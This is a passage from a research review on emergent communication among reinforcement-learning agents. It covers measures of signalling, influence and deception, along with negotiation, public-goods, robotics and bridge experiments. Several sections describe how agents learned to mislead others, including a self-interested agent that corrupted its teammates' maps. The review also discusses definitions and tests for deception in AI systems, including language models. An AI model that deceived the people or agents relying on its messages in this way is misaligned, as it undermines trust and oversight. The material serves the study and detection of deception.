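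Movement complicates the interpretation because an agent can change what others do without informing them of anything, for example by blocking a corridor. To isolate the signal's effect, the experimenter has to change what the receiver observes without changing what it can physically do.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through a message channel must be useful to the listener, because a listener can ignore messages that don't help it. Their results fit this argument, since agents that were more easily influenced by messages earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. They add that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence over time, and that the argument may not hold for single encounters. It may also fail when a listener cannot tell who is lying. In the food example, where 80% of senders are honest, the receiver follows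 every message, so liars have as much influence as honest senders.

### Silencing and replacing messages

A simpler causal test is to silence the channel. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) compares how well agents perform with their learned messages and with every incoming message replaced by a silence symbol. A drop in performance under silence suggests that the agents rely on the channel.

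Lowe and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a drop. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data, so sudden silence may confuse a receiver even if the messages contained nothing useful. Silence may also have a meaning. If a scout normally stays quiet when there is no danger, silencing it when there is danger gives the others a false all-clear.

Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without it from the start. Researchers can also give the receiver familiar messages unrelated to the current state. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports such a test for a task in which guessing succeeds half the time. The receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50% with none. Replacing the message while holding the receiver's situation fixed changed the probability of its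 action by 0.998 on average. This is strong evidence of listening, though only in a task designed for the purpose. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses similar interventions on language models that exchange internal numerical representations instead of text.

### Training agents to signal and listen

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned these measures into training objectives. They wanted to stop agents from getting stuck in the babbling equilibrium, which can happen because a speaker's symbols are almost random at the start of learning.

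Their first bias encourages positive signalling. It adds the following quantity to what the speaker's training maximises:

λH(m) − [H(m | x) − H*]²

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, x is everything the speaker has experienced so far, λ is a weight and H* is a target value. The speaker scores well if its messages vary overall but are fairly predictable in any particular situation. The second bias encourages positive listening by rewarding the listener for the difference between its action probabilities with and without the messages:

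Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

Here x is the listener's experience, x′ is the same experience with the messages removed, and π̄ is an estimate of what the listener would do without them.

In one test, each agent saw a different handwritten digit and the listener had to give the sum. Without communication, the listener could be right at most one time in ten. None of the 50 runs with neither bias achieved an average reward above 0.2. The success rate rose to 88% with the listening bias alone, 98% with the signalling bias alone, and 100% with both. In a harder game, one agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels and only the other could reach it. The proportion of successful runs rose from 28% with neither bias to 94% with both.

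Eccles and colleagues then took over the channel in the treasure game and repeatedly sent the symbol most closely associated with one tunnel. In a typical successful pair, the collector reached that tunnel in about 36 steps on average, compared with 101 without the intervention. This shows that the collector acted on the symbol and that a false message could easily have misled it. Eccles and colleagues caution that both biases may make agents easier to exploit when interests differ.

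A high score on a measure is poor evidence that agents communicate usefully if they were trained to score well on it. Eccles and colleagues note that most policies satisfying their biases do not earn high rewards. They also tried rewarding the speaker for its influence, as Jaques and colleagues had done, and found no benefit in the digit task. They suggest that a speaker can maximise its influence with messages unrelated to the digit it sees.

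### Equal information, opposite effects

None of these measures can distinguish an honest signal from a misleading one. Suppose an agent is heading for one of two goals, A or B, which are equally likely, and an observer wants to know which. An honest agent takes its first step towards its real goal with probability 0.9. Before the step, the observer's uncertainty is one bit. Afterwards, if the observer knows the agent's habits, the remaining uncertainty is

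−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the step carries about 0.53 bits.

If an agent instead takes its first step towards the wrong goal with probability 0.9, the step still carries 0.53 bits, because an observer who knew this could reverse the direction and infer the goal just as reliably. The formula measures how closely steps and goals are related, so swapping the labels on the steps doesn't change the result.

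Causal influence also gives honest and misleading steps equal scores. Suppose the observer is a guard that has only met honest agents and goes to whichever goal it thinks is more likely. It goes to A after a step towards A and to B after a step towards B. Averaged over the two steps, its probability of going to A is 0.5, so each step has an influence of log₂(1/0.5), or one bit, whether or not the agent is honest.

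### Beliefs and payoffs

The probability that the guard assigns to the true goal distinguishes the two agents. It starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.9 after an honest agent's usual step or falls to 0.1 after a misleading agent's.

A single fall in the probability the guard puts on the truth doesn't prove deception, because an honest agent also steps the wrong way one time in ten. The experimenter therefore has to average over many rounds. For a guard used to honest agents, the average probability on the truth is 0.82 when the agent is honest (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.18 when it is misleading.

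Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, use a similar test for conversations, such as one in which a seller describes a house to a buyer. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(1/n) × (|φ − b_after| − |φ − b_before|)

where φ is the truth about each feature of the house, b is the listener's belief about it, and n is the number of things the speaker says. The differences are added up over all the features. In the example with the guard, φ is 1 for the true goal and n is 1, so the usual misleading step scores 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 and the usual honest step scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. An older measure that records only the size of the change in belief gives 0.4 for both.

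Abdulhai and colleagues compared these measures with people's ratings of 60 dialogues. Belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.79, and the older measure at 0.74. That difference is small for so few dialogues. The stronger argument for belief misalignment is that it takes account of the truth. The researchers estimated the listener's beliefs by asking a language model, which isn't possible with a small network trained from scratch. An experimenter could infer such a network's beliefs from its choices, or train a second network to predict them from the first network's internal activity. The second method may detect information that the first network has but doesn't use.

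Payoffs provide another test. Suppose the guard earns 1 if it goes to the agent's real goal, and the agent earns 1 if the guard goes elsewhere.

| Situation | Guard's probability on the truth after the usual step | Guard's average payoff | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard cannot see the step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest agent, guard used to honest agents | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Misleading agent, guard used to honest agents | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
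| Misleading agent, guard used to misleading agents | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The guard forms a false belief that benefits the agent only in the third case. In the fourth, the agent behaves the same way, but the guard has learned to reverse the signal. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic analysis of communication, similarly finds that a predictable bias in messages does not distort the receiver's belief. An experimenter therefore can't identify deception from the sender's behaviour alone, and has to measure the receiver at the same point in training. Learning doesn't always protect the guard, though, because misleading agents can keep succeeding as long as most agents are honest, as in the food example.

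Researchers need to measure both beliefs and payoffs to identify deception. An agent could earn more by physically blocking a guard without deceiving it, and a change in the guard's beliefs doesn't show who benefits. The choice of baseline also matters. Eccles and colleagues compare the best reward a listener could get using the current messages with the best it could get without them. This measures how useful the messages could be, but a test for deception needs the payoffs that agents actually receive. Noukhovitch and colleagues also separate communication from manipulation in experiments with conflicting interests.

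Measuring concealment requires a comparison with an honest agent. If the agent takes its first step at random, the step carries no information and the guard's belief stays at 0.5. Both payoffs are the same as when the guard can't see the step, so comparing against that baseline shows no effect. But the concealing agent's payoff is 0.5, while an honest agent's is 0.1. Mutual information is useful here because it falls from 0.53 bits with the honest agent to zero with the concealing one.

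### Whether deception requires intent

The belief and payoff tests could still count an accident as deception. Suppose an agent heading for A must first step towards B because a wall blocks the direct route. The guard goes to B and the agent benefits, but the agent would have taken that route even if nobody had been watching.

In 2023, Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception for causal games, which represent how agents' decisions affect one another and their rewards. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) summarise it in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent S deceives another agent T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the claim although it is false, and S does not believe it. An outcome is intentional if it is the reason the agent chose its policy over an alternative. The test is whether the alternative would have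 been just as good for the agent if that outcome were guaranteed.

In the goal example, suppose the guard were guaranteed to go to the wrong place. An agent that steps towards B only to mislead the guard could then walk straight to A and do just as well, so its deception was intentional. If the agent steps towards B because the wall is in the way, heading straight for A would still be worse, so misleading the guard was a side effect. An experimenter could check this by retraining the agent against a guard that always goes to the wrong goal. If the step towards B served only to mislead and otherwise lowered the agent's reward, the retrained agent should no longer take it.

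Besides measurements of beliefs and payoffs, this definition requires evidence about what the agent would have done under other conditions and what it believes. Starace and colleagues nevertheless call the definition functional, because it can be tested without access to an agent's internal representations. For algorithms, they replace the condition about belief with a requirement that the algorithm not operate as though the claim were true. The agent in the example meets this requirement because it ends up at A. The requirement is harder to check when a sender reports on something it may have misperceived. The definition also excludes pure concealment, because a guard that remains undecided believes nothing false.

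Researchers disagree about whether the definition of deception should include intent. *AI Deception* (2025) and *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) use functional definitions that leave it out. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), however, requires a deceiver to keep an accurate representation of the truth while misleading another agent, and urges caution where experiments can't establish this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also treats deception as intentional, but it attributes a belief to a system whenever doing so helps to predict the system's behaviour.

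The choice depends partly on the purpose of the research. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to show that deception explains a model's behaviour. An experiment on emergence needs to show this, specifically that a misleading signal arose because it misled. Ward and colleagues' test of intent is useful here even to researchers who doubt that small networks have intentions, because it compares policies and their rewards.

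## Experiments in which agents with conflicting interests exchange messages

A sender can benefit from lying when it gains from a receiver's mistake. Since 2018, researchers have trained agents in several games where this is possible, though in most of them the players' interests partly overlap. In some of these experiments the agents' messages carry no information, and in one an agent learned to send its neighbours false maps.

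### Dividing items with private values

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. In each round, the pool holds up to five of each item, and each agent has a private value from 0 to 10 for each type. The agents take turns either accepting the other's latest offer, which ends the round, or making a new one. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The number of turns varies at random between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit the first agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

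In one recorded round there were five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued each pepper at 8, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while the second valued them at 8, 3 and 2. The first agent opened by asking for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, although there was only one strawberry. After two more offers, the second agent asked for four peppers and one cherry. That division is worth 37 to the first agent and 35 to the second. Their combined 72 is within 7% of the best possible total, 77.

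The agents could have two channels. One carried their offers, which had a fixed meaning and bound the sender. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols and was cheap talk, so an agent could use it to promise one division and then ask for another. Researchers have since studied this kind of broken promise in language models. When Cao and colleagues closed the offer channel, the agents still made offers and the accepted offer still determined the division, but neither agent could see the other's offers.

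Self-interested agents earned the value of their own share, and "prosocial" agents earned the sum of both shares. Cao and colleagues trained both kinds with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than usual. The scores below are fractions of the best possible total, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Open channels | Self-interested pair | Prosocial pair |
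|---|---|---|
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Offers and symbols | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Symbols helped the prosocial agents but not the self-interested ones, which needed to see each other's offers. Cao and colleagues then trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from their messages and the item pool. It got 81% of the second agent's values right for prosocial pairs, compared with 25% for self-interested pairs and 20% by chance. The first agent's messages revealed little in either kind of pair. So in prosocial pairs, the second agent reported its values and the first worked out the division.

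Cao and colleagues conclude that language needs cooperation to emerge, citing Crawford and Sobel. But Crawford and Sobel's model allows vague messages when the conflict is small. Cao and colleagues also suspect that their agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier rounds, so neither could punish the other for a misleading message.

The self-interested agents didn't lie either. Most of their messages were strings of one repeated symbol, whatever the items were, so they could be neither true nor false. Their hidden offers were greedier, and which of the two agents took everything varied at random.

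A further experiment shows that an agent can exploit others without deceiving them. Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten, some self-interested and some prosocial. When a self-interested agent moved first, could see offers and trained in a community with five prosocial members, it took 82% of the value available to it from those members. It took all of that value when it could also tell its partners apart. A prosocial partner counts the other agent's gain as its own, so it may give everything away without holding any false belief.

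### Adjusting the conflict by degrees

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested how much agents' interests can conflict before communication fails. In their game, the sender sends a message about its target, a point on a circle, and the receiver then chooses a point on the same circle. Each agent wants the chosen point to be as close as possible to its own target. The receiver's target is b degrees around the circle from the sender's. When b is 0°, the agents want the same thing, and when b is 180°, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

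Without a useful message, the receiver's choice is on average 90° away from each target. Suppose b, the angle between the two targets, is 60° and the receiver learns exactly where the sender's target is. The receiver then goes to its own target, so its error is 0° and the sender's is 60°, and both do better than without communication. If b is 120°, the same honest message leaves the sender with an error of 120°, which is worse than the 90° it would average by sending nothing useful.

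Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning did communicate under partial conflict. They exchanged less information as b increased, and almost none once b reached about 120°. These results contradict the broad claim that self-interested agents can't develop a code, but support the narrower claim that they need some shared interest to do so.

The codes probably weren't stable in the strict sense. In Crawford and Sobel's model, each interval has to be longer than the one before it by a fixed amount, which is impossible all the way round a circle because the last interval borders the first. So for any bias between 0° and 180°, at least one agent could do better by changing its strategy. The agents may have kept communicating because they adjusted to each other gradually instead of switching immediately to their best responses.

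Noukhovitch and colleagues count an exchange as communication only if both agents benefit. They call it manipulation when the receiver uses the sender's message to reach its own target and leaves the sender worse off than silence would. The sender's message is informative in this case, although the term may suggest a lying sender.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game and could not reproduce the cheap-talk result of Cao and colleagues. When they made it possible to mask offers, the first agent hid its own. Hiding an offer lets an agent ask for everything while the other has to accept or refuse without seeing it. If hiding the offers earned the first agent more than showing them would have, this was concealment. The researchers then slightly changed the rule for ending a round so that both agents stood to gain from communicating, and self-interested agents began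 to communicate. Their earlier failure to communicate therefore depended at least partly on the rules of that game.

### A self-interested agent in a trained team

The clearest case of agents using a learned code to mislead comes from robotics. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a cooperative team to communicate, then replaced one member with an agent that optimized only its own reward.

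In their coverage task, six agents explore a grid and each earns a reward for entering a cell that no agent has visited. An agent observes nearby obstacles, its own position and the cells it has visited. It doesn't observe where the others have been, so it has to rely on messages to learn that.

Those messages are lists of numbers. Each agent's network converts the agent's observation into such a list and sends it to every agent within range, and these agents pass the information on. A graph neural network adds up what arrives from agents one link away, two links away and so on, applies learned weights to each sum, and passes the result to the part of the network that chooses a move. Nobody specifies what the numbers should mean. The training algorithm can calculate how a small change in one agent's message would have changed another agent's choice, and it adjusts the messages accordingly.

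During this first stage, training reinforced each agent's actions according to how much they benefited the whole team. Communication raised the average reward from 63.2 to 67.1. In a version where only the cells on one side of the grid counted, it raised the average from 38.9 to 52.9. In a third task, path planning, 16 agents each earned a reward for every time step spent at their own goal. They had to avoid each other because each cell could hold only one agent. Communication raised the average in this task from 22.4 to 29.1.

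In the second stage, Blumenkamp and Prorok froze the team's networks and trained the self-interested agent with this gradient:

E[Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) × Aₙ]

Here πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability of agent j's action given all the agents' observations, Aₙ is how much better than expected the self-interested agent did, and the gradient is taken only over that agent's own parameters. The formula does not reward false messages as such. Because the sum covers every agent, including the team members, if a team member happened to make a move that helped the self-interested agent, training adjusted the self-interested agent's messages to make that move more likely.

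| Task | Average reward | Self-interested agent silent | Self-interested agent sends messages | After the team adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team member | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage | Self-interested agent | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| One-sided coverage | Team member | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| One-sided coverage | Self-interested agent | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team member | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
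| Path planning | Self-interested agent | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Messages more than doubled the self-interested agent's reward in the coverage and path-planning tasks and more than tripled it in one-sided coverage. In one-sided coverage, the five team members and the self-interested agent together earned about 265 whether or not it sent messages, so its gain came entirely from the team. The damage was far worse in path planning, where each of the 15 team members lost about 19 on average while the self-interested agent gained about 20.

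To find out what the self-interested agent was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter network on data from only the cooperative agents to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the network scored 0.82 for cooperative agents in the coverage task and 0.29 for the self-interested one. The gap was similar in the other tasks (0.66 against 0.11, and 1.00 against 0.32).

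Blumenkamp and Prorok also decoded the team members' internal estimates of which cells had been covered, and found that the self-interested agent's messages had made those estimates wrong. So there is evidence of a false belief as well as evidence that the sender benefited. A low score alone could have meant that the agent was sending noise. In a version with a physical barrier, where the agents did not compete for the same cells, the messages made no difference to performance, which suggests that the agent misled the others only when it had something to gain.

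In the last stage, the team resumed training alongside the self-interested agent. The team recovered nearly all its losses, and the self-interested agent ended up with less than it had earned without communicating, so this deception worked only on receivers that had stopped learning. The rewards alone don't show whether the team members learned to ignore its messages or to interpret them differently.

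Three features of the experiment limit what it shows. The self-interested agent was trained with access to the team's networks, so it could calculate which messages would produce a useful response. An ordinary rival would have to learn this by trial and error. The two sides also learned in turn, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave simultaneous training to future work. Finally, they compare misleading messages with silence. An agent that moved selfishly but reported its observations honestly would have been a better baseline, because the difference would then measure the benefit of misleading others rather than of communicating at all.

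### When only one agent knows the stakes

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, trained both agents at the same time and gave neither access to the other's network. In their two-player game, each agent has 4 coins and either contributes them all to a common pot or keeps them. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally. An agent's payoff is therefore

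2f × (number of contributors) + 4 if it keeps its own coins

Contributing costs an agent 4 coins and returns 2f to it, so the agent gains only when f is above 2. The researchers drew f at random from 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. At 0.5, contributions reduce the total number of coins. At 1.5, the agents do better if both contribute than if neither does (6 coins each instead of 4), but each can gain more by keeping its coins and sharing the return on the other's contribution. At 2.5 and 3.5, their interests agree.

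One agent observed f exactly, while the other observed it with a random error whose standard deviation was 2, which is large because the values of f were only 3 apart. The informed agent sent the other a symbol before both chose at the same time. Each agent learned independently with REINFORCE. The arrows below show how the results changed when Orzan and colleagues added the messages. The payoffs, in coins, follow from the contribution rates they report.

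| Factor f | Uncertain agent's contribution rate | Uncertain agent's payoff | Informed agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 → 0.95 | 3.49 → 1.24 | 4.17 → 4.68 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 → 0.96 | 3.67 → 3.55 | 5.07 → 6.71 |
| 2.5 | 0.61 → 0.97 | 9.61 → 9.42 | 8.05 → 9.74 |
| 3.5 | 0.80 → 0.97 | 13.40 → 13.21 | 12.60 → 13.49 |

When f was 0.5, the informed agent kept its coins 91% of the time while the uncertain agent gave its coins away. Orzan and colleagues describe this as deception, and it fits the functional definition. The messages led the uncertain agent to behave as though f were high, and the informed agent profited.

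The figures also raise a problem, because an agent that learned only from reward should eventually discover that it would do better to ignore the messages and rely on its own blurred observation, as it did before. With messages, the uncertain agent contributes at almost the same rate whatever f is, as though it had learned nothing about f. Its average payoff over the four values of f falls from about 7.5 coins to 6.9.

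One possible explanation is that the listener didn't learn only from reward. Orzan and colleagues used both of the training biases that Eccles and colleagues warned could make agents easier to exploit. Without a comparison that omits the listening bias, it is hard to tell how much of the deception came from the informed agent's interests and how much from training the listener to be influenced by messages.

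Results from the three-player game add to this doubt. In one condition, all three agents were uncertain about f and estimated it with a statistical model of their past observations. When f was 0.5, messages raised their average contribution rate from 0.01 to 0.73. Nobody profited, because the group got back only 2 coins for every 4 contributed. Messages can therefore increase contributions in these games even when no deceiver benefits.

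Orzan and colleagues suggest that modelling uncertainty protects an agent from deception, but the protection doesn't seem to carry over to larger groups. In the two-player game, messages raised the contribution rate of an uncertain agent with such a model only from 0.36 to 0.47 when f was 0.5. In a game with one informed agent and two uncertain ones, the rate rose from 0.33 to 0.77 with the model and from 0.32 to 0.54 without it.

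Messages could also help both agents when they were equally uncertain. In the two-player game with f at 1.5, two such agents with the model contributed 16% of the time without messages and 65% with them, and both did better. With the same channel and training method, one agent gained at the other's expense when their knowledge differed.

### Competing teams with honest teammates

Competition doesn't necessarily give a sender a reason to mislead its listener. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020) adapted a cooperative game so that two teams compete. In each team, one agent sees an object, and the two teammates exchange symbols so that the other can find out two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape.

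| | Team 2 right | Team 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 right | Both earn R | Team 1 earns R, Team 2 loses 100R |
| Team 1 wrong | Team 1 loses 100R, Team 2 earns R | Both lose 10R |

Teammates share a payoff, as in a reference game, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues likewise say that the agents who communicate in this game are really cooperating. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a 2023 review of emergent communication, also separates cooperation within a team from competition between teams.

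In some versions, agents could overhear the other team, which creates a possible but limited motive for deception. Misleading the rival would benefit a team only when the team itself answers wrongly, because it then loses 10R instead of 100R if the rival is wrong too. A team that answers correctly earns R whatever its rival does. But the rival overhears the same messages that the team's own members need, so a misleading message would have to confuse the rival without confusing the sender's teammate.

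Liang and colleagues did not test for this. They tested whether competition improves communication within a team, and they report that it does. The original cooperative team answered 45.6% of new questions correctly, while the winning team in the most successful competitive version answered 78.3%. Part of that difference comes from selecting the winner. The losing team in that version scored 28.3%, so the two teams averaged 53.3%. When Liang and colleagues trained two cooperative teams separately and picked the better one, the two averaged 48.1%. Each version had ten runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the evidence for a general benefit is weak.

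Liang and colleagues replaced all overheard messages with zeros when they tested the teams, so false messages from the rival could not have directly lowered the losing team's score. Any harm must have happened during training, and the simplest explanation is that training stopped as soon as the first team had mastered its questions, before the slower team had caught up.

### Unseen movements and codes that never form

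In almost all of these experiments, the designers decided in advance where signals could appear. The agents on the circle and in the public goods game have no bodies to move. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents move but don't observe each other, so an agent can't mislead a neighbour by setting off in the wrong direction. It can communicate where it has been only through the message channel.

The negotiation game is a partial exception. Cao and colleagues found that prosocial agents with only the offer channel scored slightly worse than those with no channel, 0.93 against 0.95, but did better than them when the agents always had the full ten turns. Cao and colleagues think the agents were slowly learning to use their offers as a code, and compare this to bidding in bridge, where a bid both commits a player and informs a partner. An offer used this way is an ordinary action that also serves as a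 signal. Because these agents shared a reward, they had no reason to mislead each other.

When agents fail to communicate, it is also hard to tell whether they have a reason not to or haven't learned how. Prosocial agents scored 0.99 with symbols alone but 0.92 when they could also see offers. They could have matched the higher score by ignoring the offers. Conflict can't explain why they didn't, because their interests were identical. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower score to training, during which the agents probably settled on using the offers because these had a meaning from the start. The same problem could have kept self-interested agents from finding a useful code.

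The prosocial agents' success with symbols shows that the networks could learn a code, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. Self-interested agents benefit less from each informative message, so random variation in reward can more easily hide that benefit during training. Blumenkamp and Prorok avoided this problem by letting the team establish its code under a shared reward before introducing any conflict. Their self-interested agent therefore started with a working code to exploit and teammates that already relied on it.

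## Experiments in which cooperating agents signal by movement

Agents that share a reward may still need to exchange information. Without a message channel, they can do so only through their movements or the ordinary moves of a game. In several experiments, agents have learned to look at a target, lead a partner to it, or bid in a way that describes their cards. The evidence that such actions carry information is strongest when one agent knows something that its partner doesn't.

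### Pointing and guiding

Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, placed agents in a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. At each time step, the agents could move, look at any location, and utter one of 20 symbols for a small penalty. Each agent had a private goal that specified an action (go to a place, look at a place or do nothing), a location and the agent that should act. The agent that had to act might not know the goal. For example, a red agent's goal might be for a blue agent to go to the green landmark. Because all the agents shared a reward, the blue agent would also benefit from going there, but it first had to find out which landmark to go to.

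In the main experiments, agents couldn't see each other, so symbols were their only way to communicate. They learned separate symbols for landmarks, actions and other agents, and their average reward in new situations was −0.392. Agents without symbols went to the middle of all the landmarks and averaged −0.920.

Mordatch and Abbeel then removed the symbols and varied what the agents could see of each other. When an agent's gaze was visible, it looked at the landmark and its partner went there. When only its position was visible, it guided its partner by going to the landmark itself, although it earned nothing for being there. When neither was visible, it pushed its partner to the landmark.

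Looking and guiding count as signals because they would be pointless if nobody could observe them. Pushing would still work unobserved, because it moves the partner without informing it of anything. An agent's gaze doesn't move anything in this world, so once others can see it, it works much like a message channel. It is even more precise than the symbols, since an agent can indicate a location directly instead of describing a landmark. Guiding is closer to animal signalling, because the agent has to use its whole body.

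Mordatch and Abbeel describe these strategies in one paragraph, with a figure showing examples and a video. They give no success rates and don't compare the agents' rewards with the −0.920 that agents earned without any communication. Their observations show that pointing and guiding can emerge, but not how reliably.

### Slow pursuers and a faster evader

The pursuit game that Grupen and colleagues studied has no message channel and no gaze. Three pursuers chase one evader and share the aim of catching it, but each learns separately. They earn 50 for a capture and lose 0.1 for every other time step. The evader doesn't learn. It chooses the heading θ that minimises

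Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ)

where rᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ is the direction in which that pursuer lies. In effect, it runs for the widest gap between the pursuers and pays more attention to the nearest ones. An agent that leaves one edge of the area reappears at the opposite edge. On an open plane, a faster evader could run away forever.

Untrained pursuers that are slower than the evader almost never catch it, so they get no reward to learn from. Grupen and colleagues dealt with this by combining two curricula. The first lowers the ratio of pursuer speed to evader speed from 1.2 to 0.4 over a series of training sessions. In the second, a simple rule steers each pursuer straight at the evader early in the first session, and the learning algorithm learns from the resulting captures even though the pursuer's own policy didn't choose the moves. This teaches each pursuer to chase before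 it has to coordinate. Neither curriculum worked on its own in ten training runs.

Grupen and colleagues compared the trained pursuers with three alternatives.

| Strategy | Responds to teammates' positions | Angle of approach at capture | Speed ratio at which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase straight at the evader | No | Any | 1.0 |
| Both curricula, teammates invisible | No | The same for each pursuer every time | About 0.8 |
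| Hand-designed encirclement | Yes | Any | About 0.8 |
| Both curricula, teammates visible | Yes | Usual angle for each pursuer, with adjustments | Still succeeds at 0.5 |

Pursuers that couldn't see each other learned fixed roles, such as always approaching from the left. These roles worked against a slower evader, but the pursuers couldn't adapt when a faster one changed direction. Pursuers that could see each other sometimes moved away from the evader to keep the formation.

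Grupen and colleagues measured implicit signalling by calculating the mutual information between one pursuer's action and another's next action. It averaged 0.375 bits per time step for trained pursuers that could see their teammates, and no more than 0.15 for the other strategies. It rose as these pursuers became slower relative to the evader, which is when they most needed to coordinate.

### Influence without private knowledge

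These figures are weaker evidence of communication than they appear. Pursuers that chased straight at the evader ignored each other, yet their influence score also rose slightly at low speeds. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination". In one example, three such pursuers formed a triangle around the evader for 60 time steps while it zigzagged in the middle. Each pursuer reacted to the evader and the evader reacted to all of them, so the pursuers' movements became related without any pursuer responding to another.

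The comparison with pursuers that couldn't see their teammates is better evidence. Grupen and colleagues trained both groups in the same way, and only the pursuers that could see each other could catch the evader when moving at half its speed. This shows that these pursuers used their teammates' positions.

It is unclear whether the pursuers communicated, because each one already observes where all the others are. Teammates can't learn anything about the world from a pursuer's movement that they haven't already seen. At most, they can learn what the pursuer will do next. In Mordatch and Abbeel's world, by contrast, the guide knows a destination that its partner doesn't. A pursuer's position still fits the definition of an implicit signal, since its teammates observe it passively and respond to it, but they might respond in the same way to a moving obstacle.

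A pursuer would come closer to communicating if it changed its path to make its plans easier for teammates to read. Experimenters could test for this by giving the teammates those plans directly and retraining the pursuer. Any detour that served only to inform them should then disappear.

Niko Grupen later developed a method that avoids phantom coordination. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), he trained agents to estimate features that people can understand, such as which way a teammate is facing, and to base their decisions on those estimates. Overwriting an estimate shows whether the agent depends on it. Teams that coordinated performed worse when estimates were overwritten, and in one team both agents relied heavily on each other's orientation. This shows that an agent uses information about its teammate, but not that the teammate turned in order to provide it.

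### Bids that describe a hand

Each player in the card game bridge has private information, which the rules allow partners to share only through legal bids. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to make their bids informative. Each agent has a belief network, which estimates the partner's private information from the partner's past actions, and a policy network, which chooses an action using that estimate and the agent's own cards.

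Training alternates between the two. The agents first learn a basic policy that ignores the partner, then repeat these steps:

1. They play many games with the current policy. The belief network learns to predict hidden information from the actions in those games.
2. The belief network stays fixed while the policy network learns to earn more reward, including a bonus for actions that improve the partner's beliefs.

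The bonus is

KL(x‖b_best) − KL(x‖b_new)

where x is the agent's actual hidden information, b_best is the partner's most accurate belief so far and b_new is its belief after the latest action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in measures of causal influence. Since x is certain, KL(x‖b) is simply −log b(x), where b(x) is the probability that the partner gives to the truth. If that probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. An agent can't collect the bonus twice by confusing its partner and then correcting the mistake, because it has to improve on the partner's best belief so far. With the opposite sign, the bonus would reward an agent for misleading its partner.

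Tian and colleagues first tested the method on a game in which two players each hold one of two cards. The first player acts, and the second sees the action but not the first player's card. In the best strategy, the first player uses one action for card 1 and another for card 2, so that the second can tell which card the first holds. Their method scored close to the best possible and much higher than ordinary reinforcement learning.

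In the bridge experiment, North and South bid while their opponents always passed. Each bid proposes a contract to win a certain number of rounds, usually with a named suit as trumps. Each new bid must be higher than the last, and the final bid sets the contract. The agents received only raw card data, but Tian and colleagues summarised the agents' bidding convention with a standard measure of a hand's strength, which gives 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. An average hand has 10 points.

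| North's opening bid | Average points in the named suit | South's estimate | Average points in the whole hand | South's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | – | – | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 club | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| 1 diamond | 4.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| 1 heart | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 spade | 4.5 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| 3 no trumps | – | – | 18.3 | 18.5 |

A low opening bid usually meant that the named suit was North's strongest, and South's estimates of North's hand were close to the real hand on average. In one deal, South bid four spades while holding only three cards in that suit. North had bid one spade earlier, and South could still infer from this that North was strong in spades, although later bids had replaced that contract.

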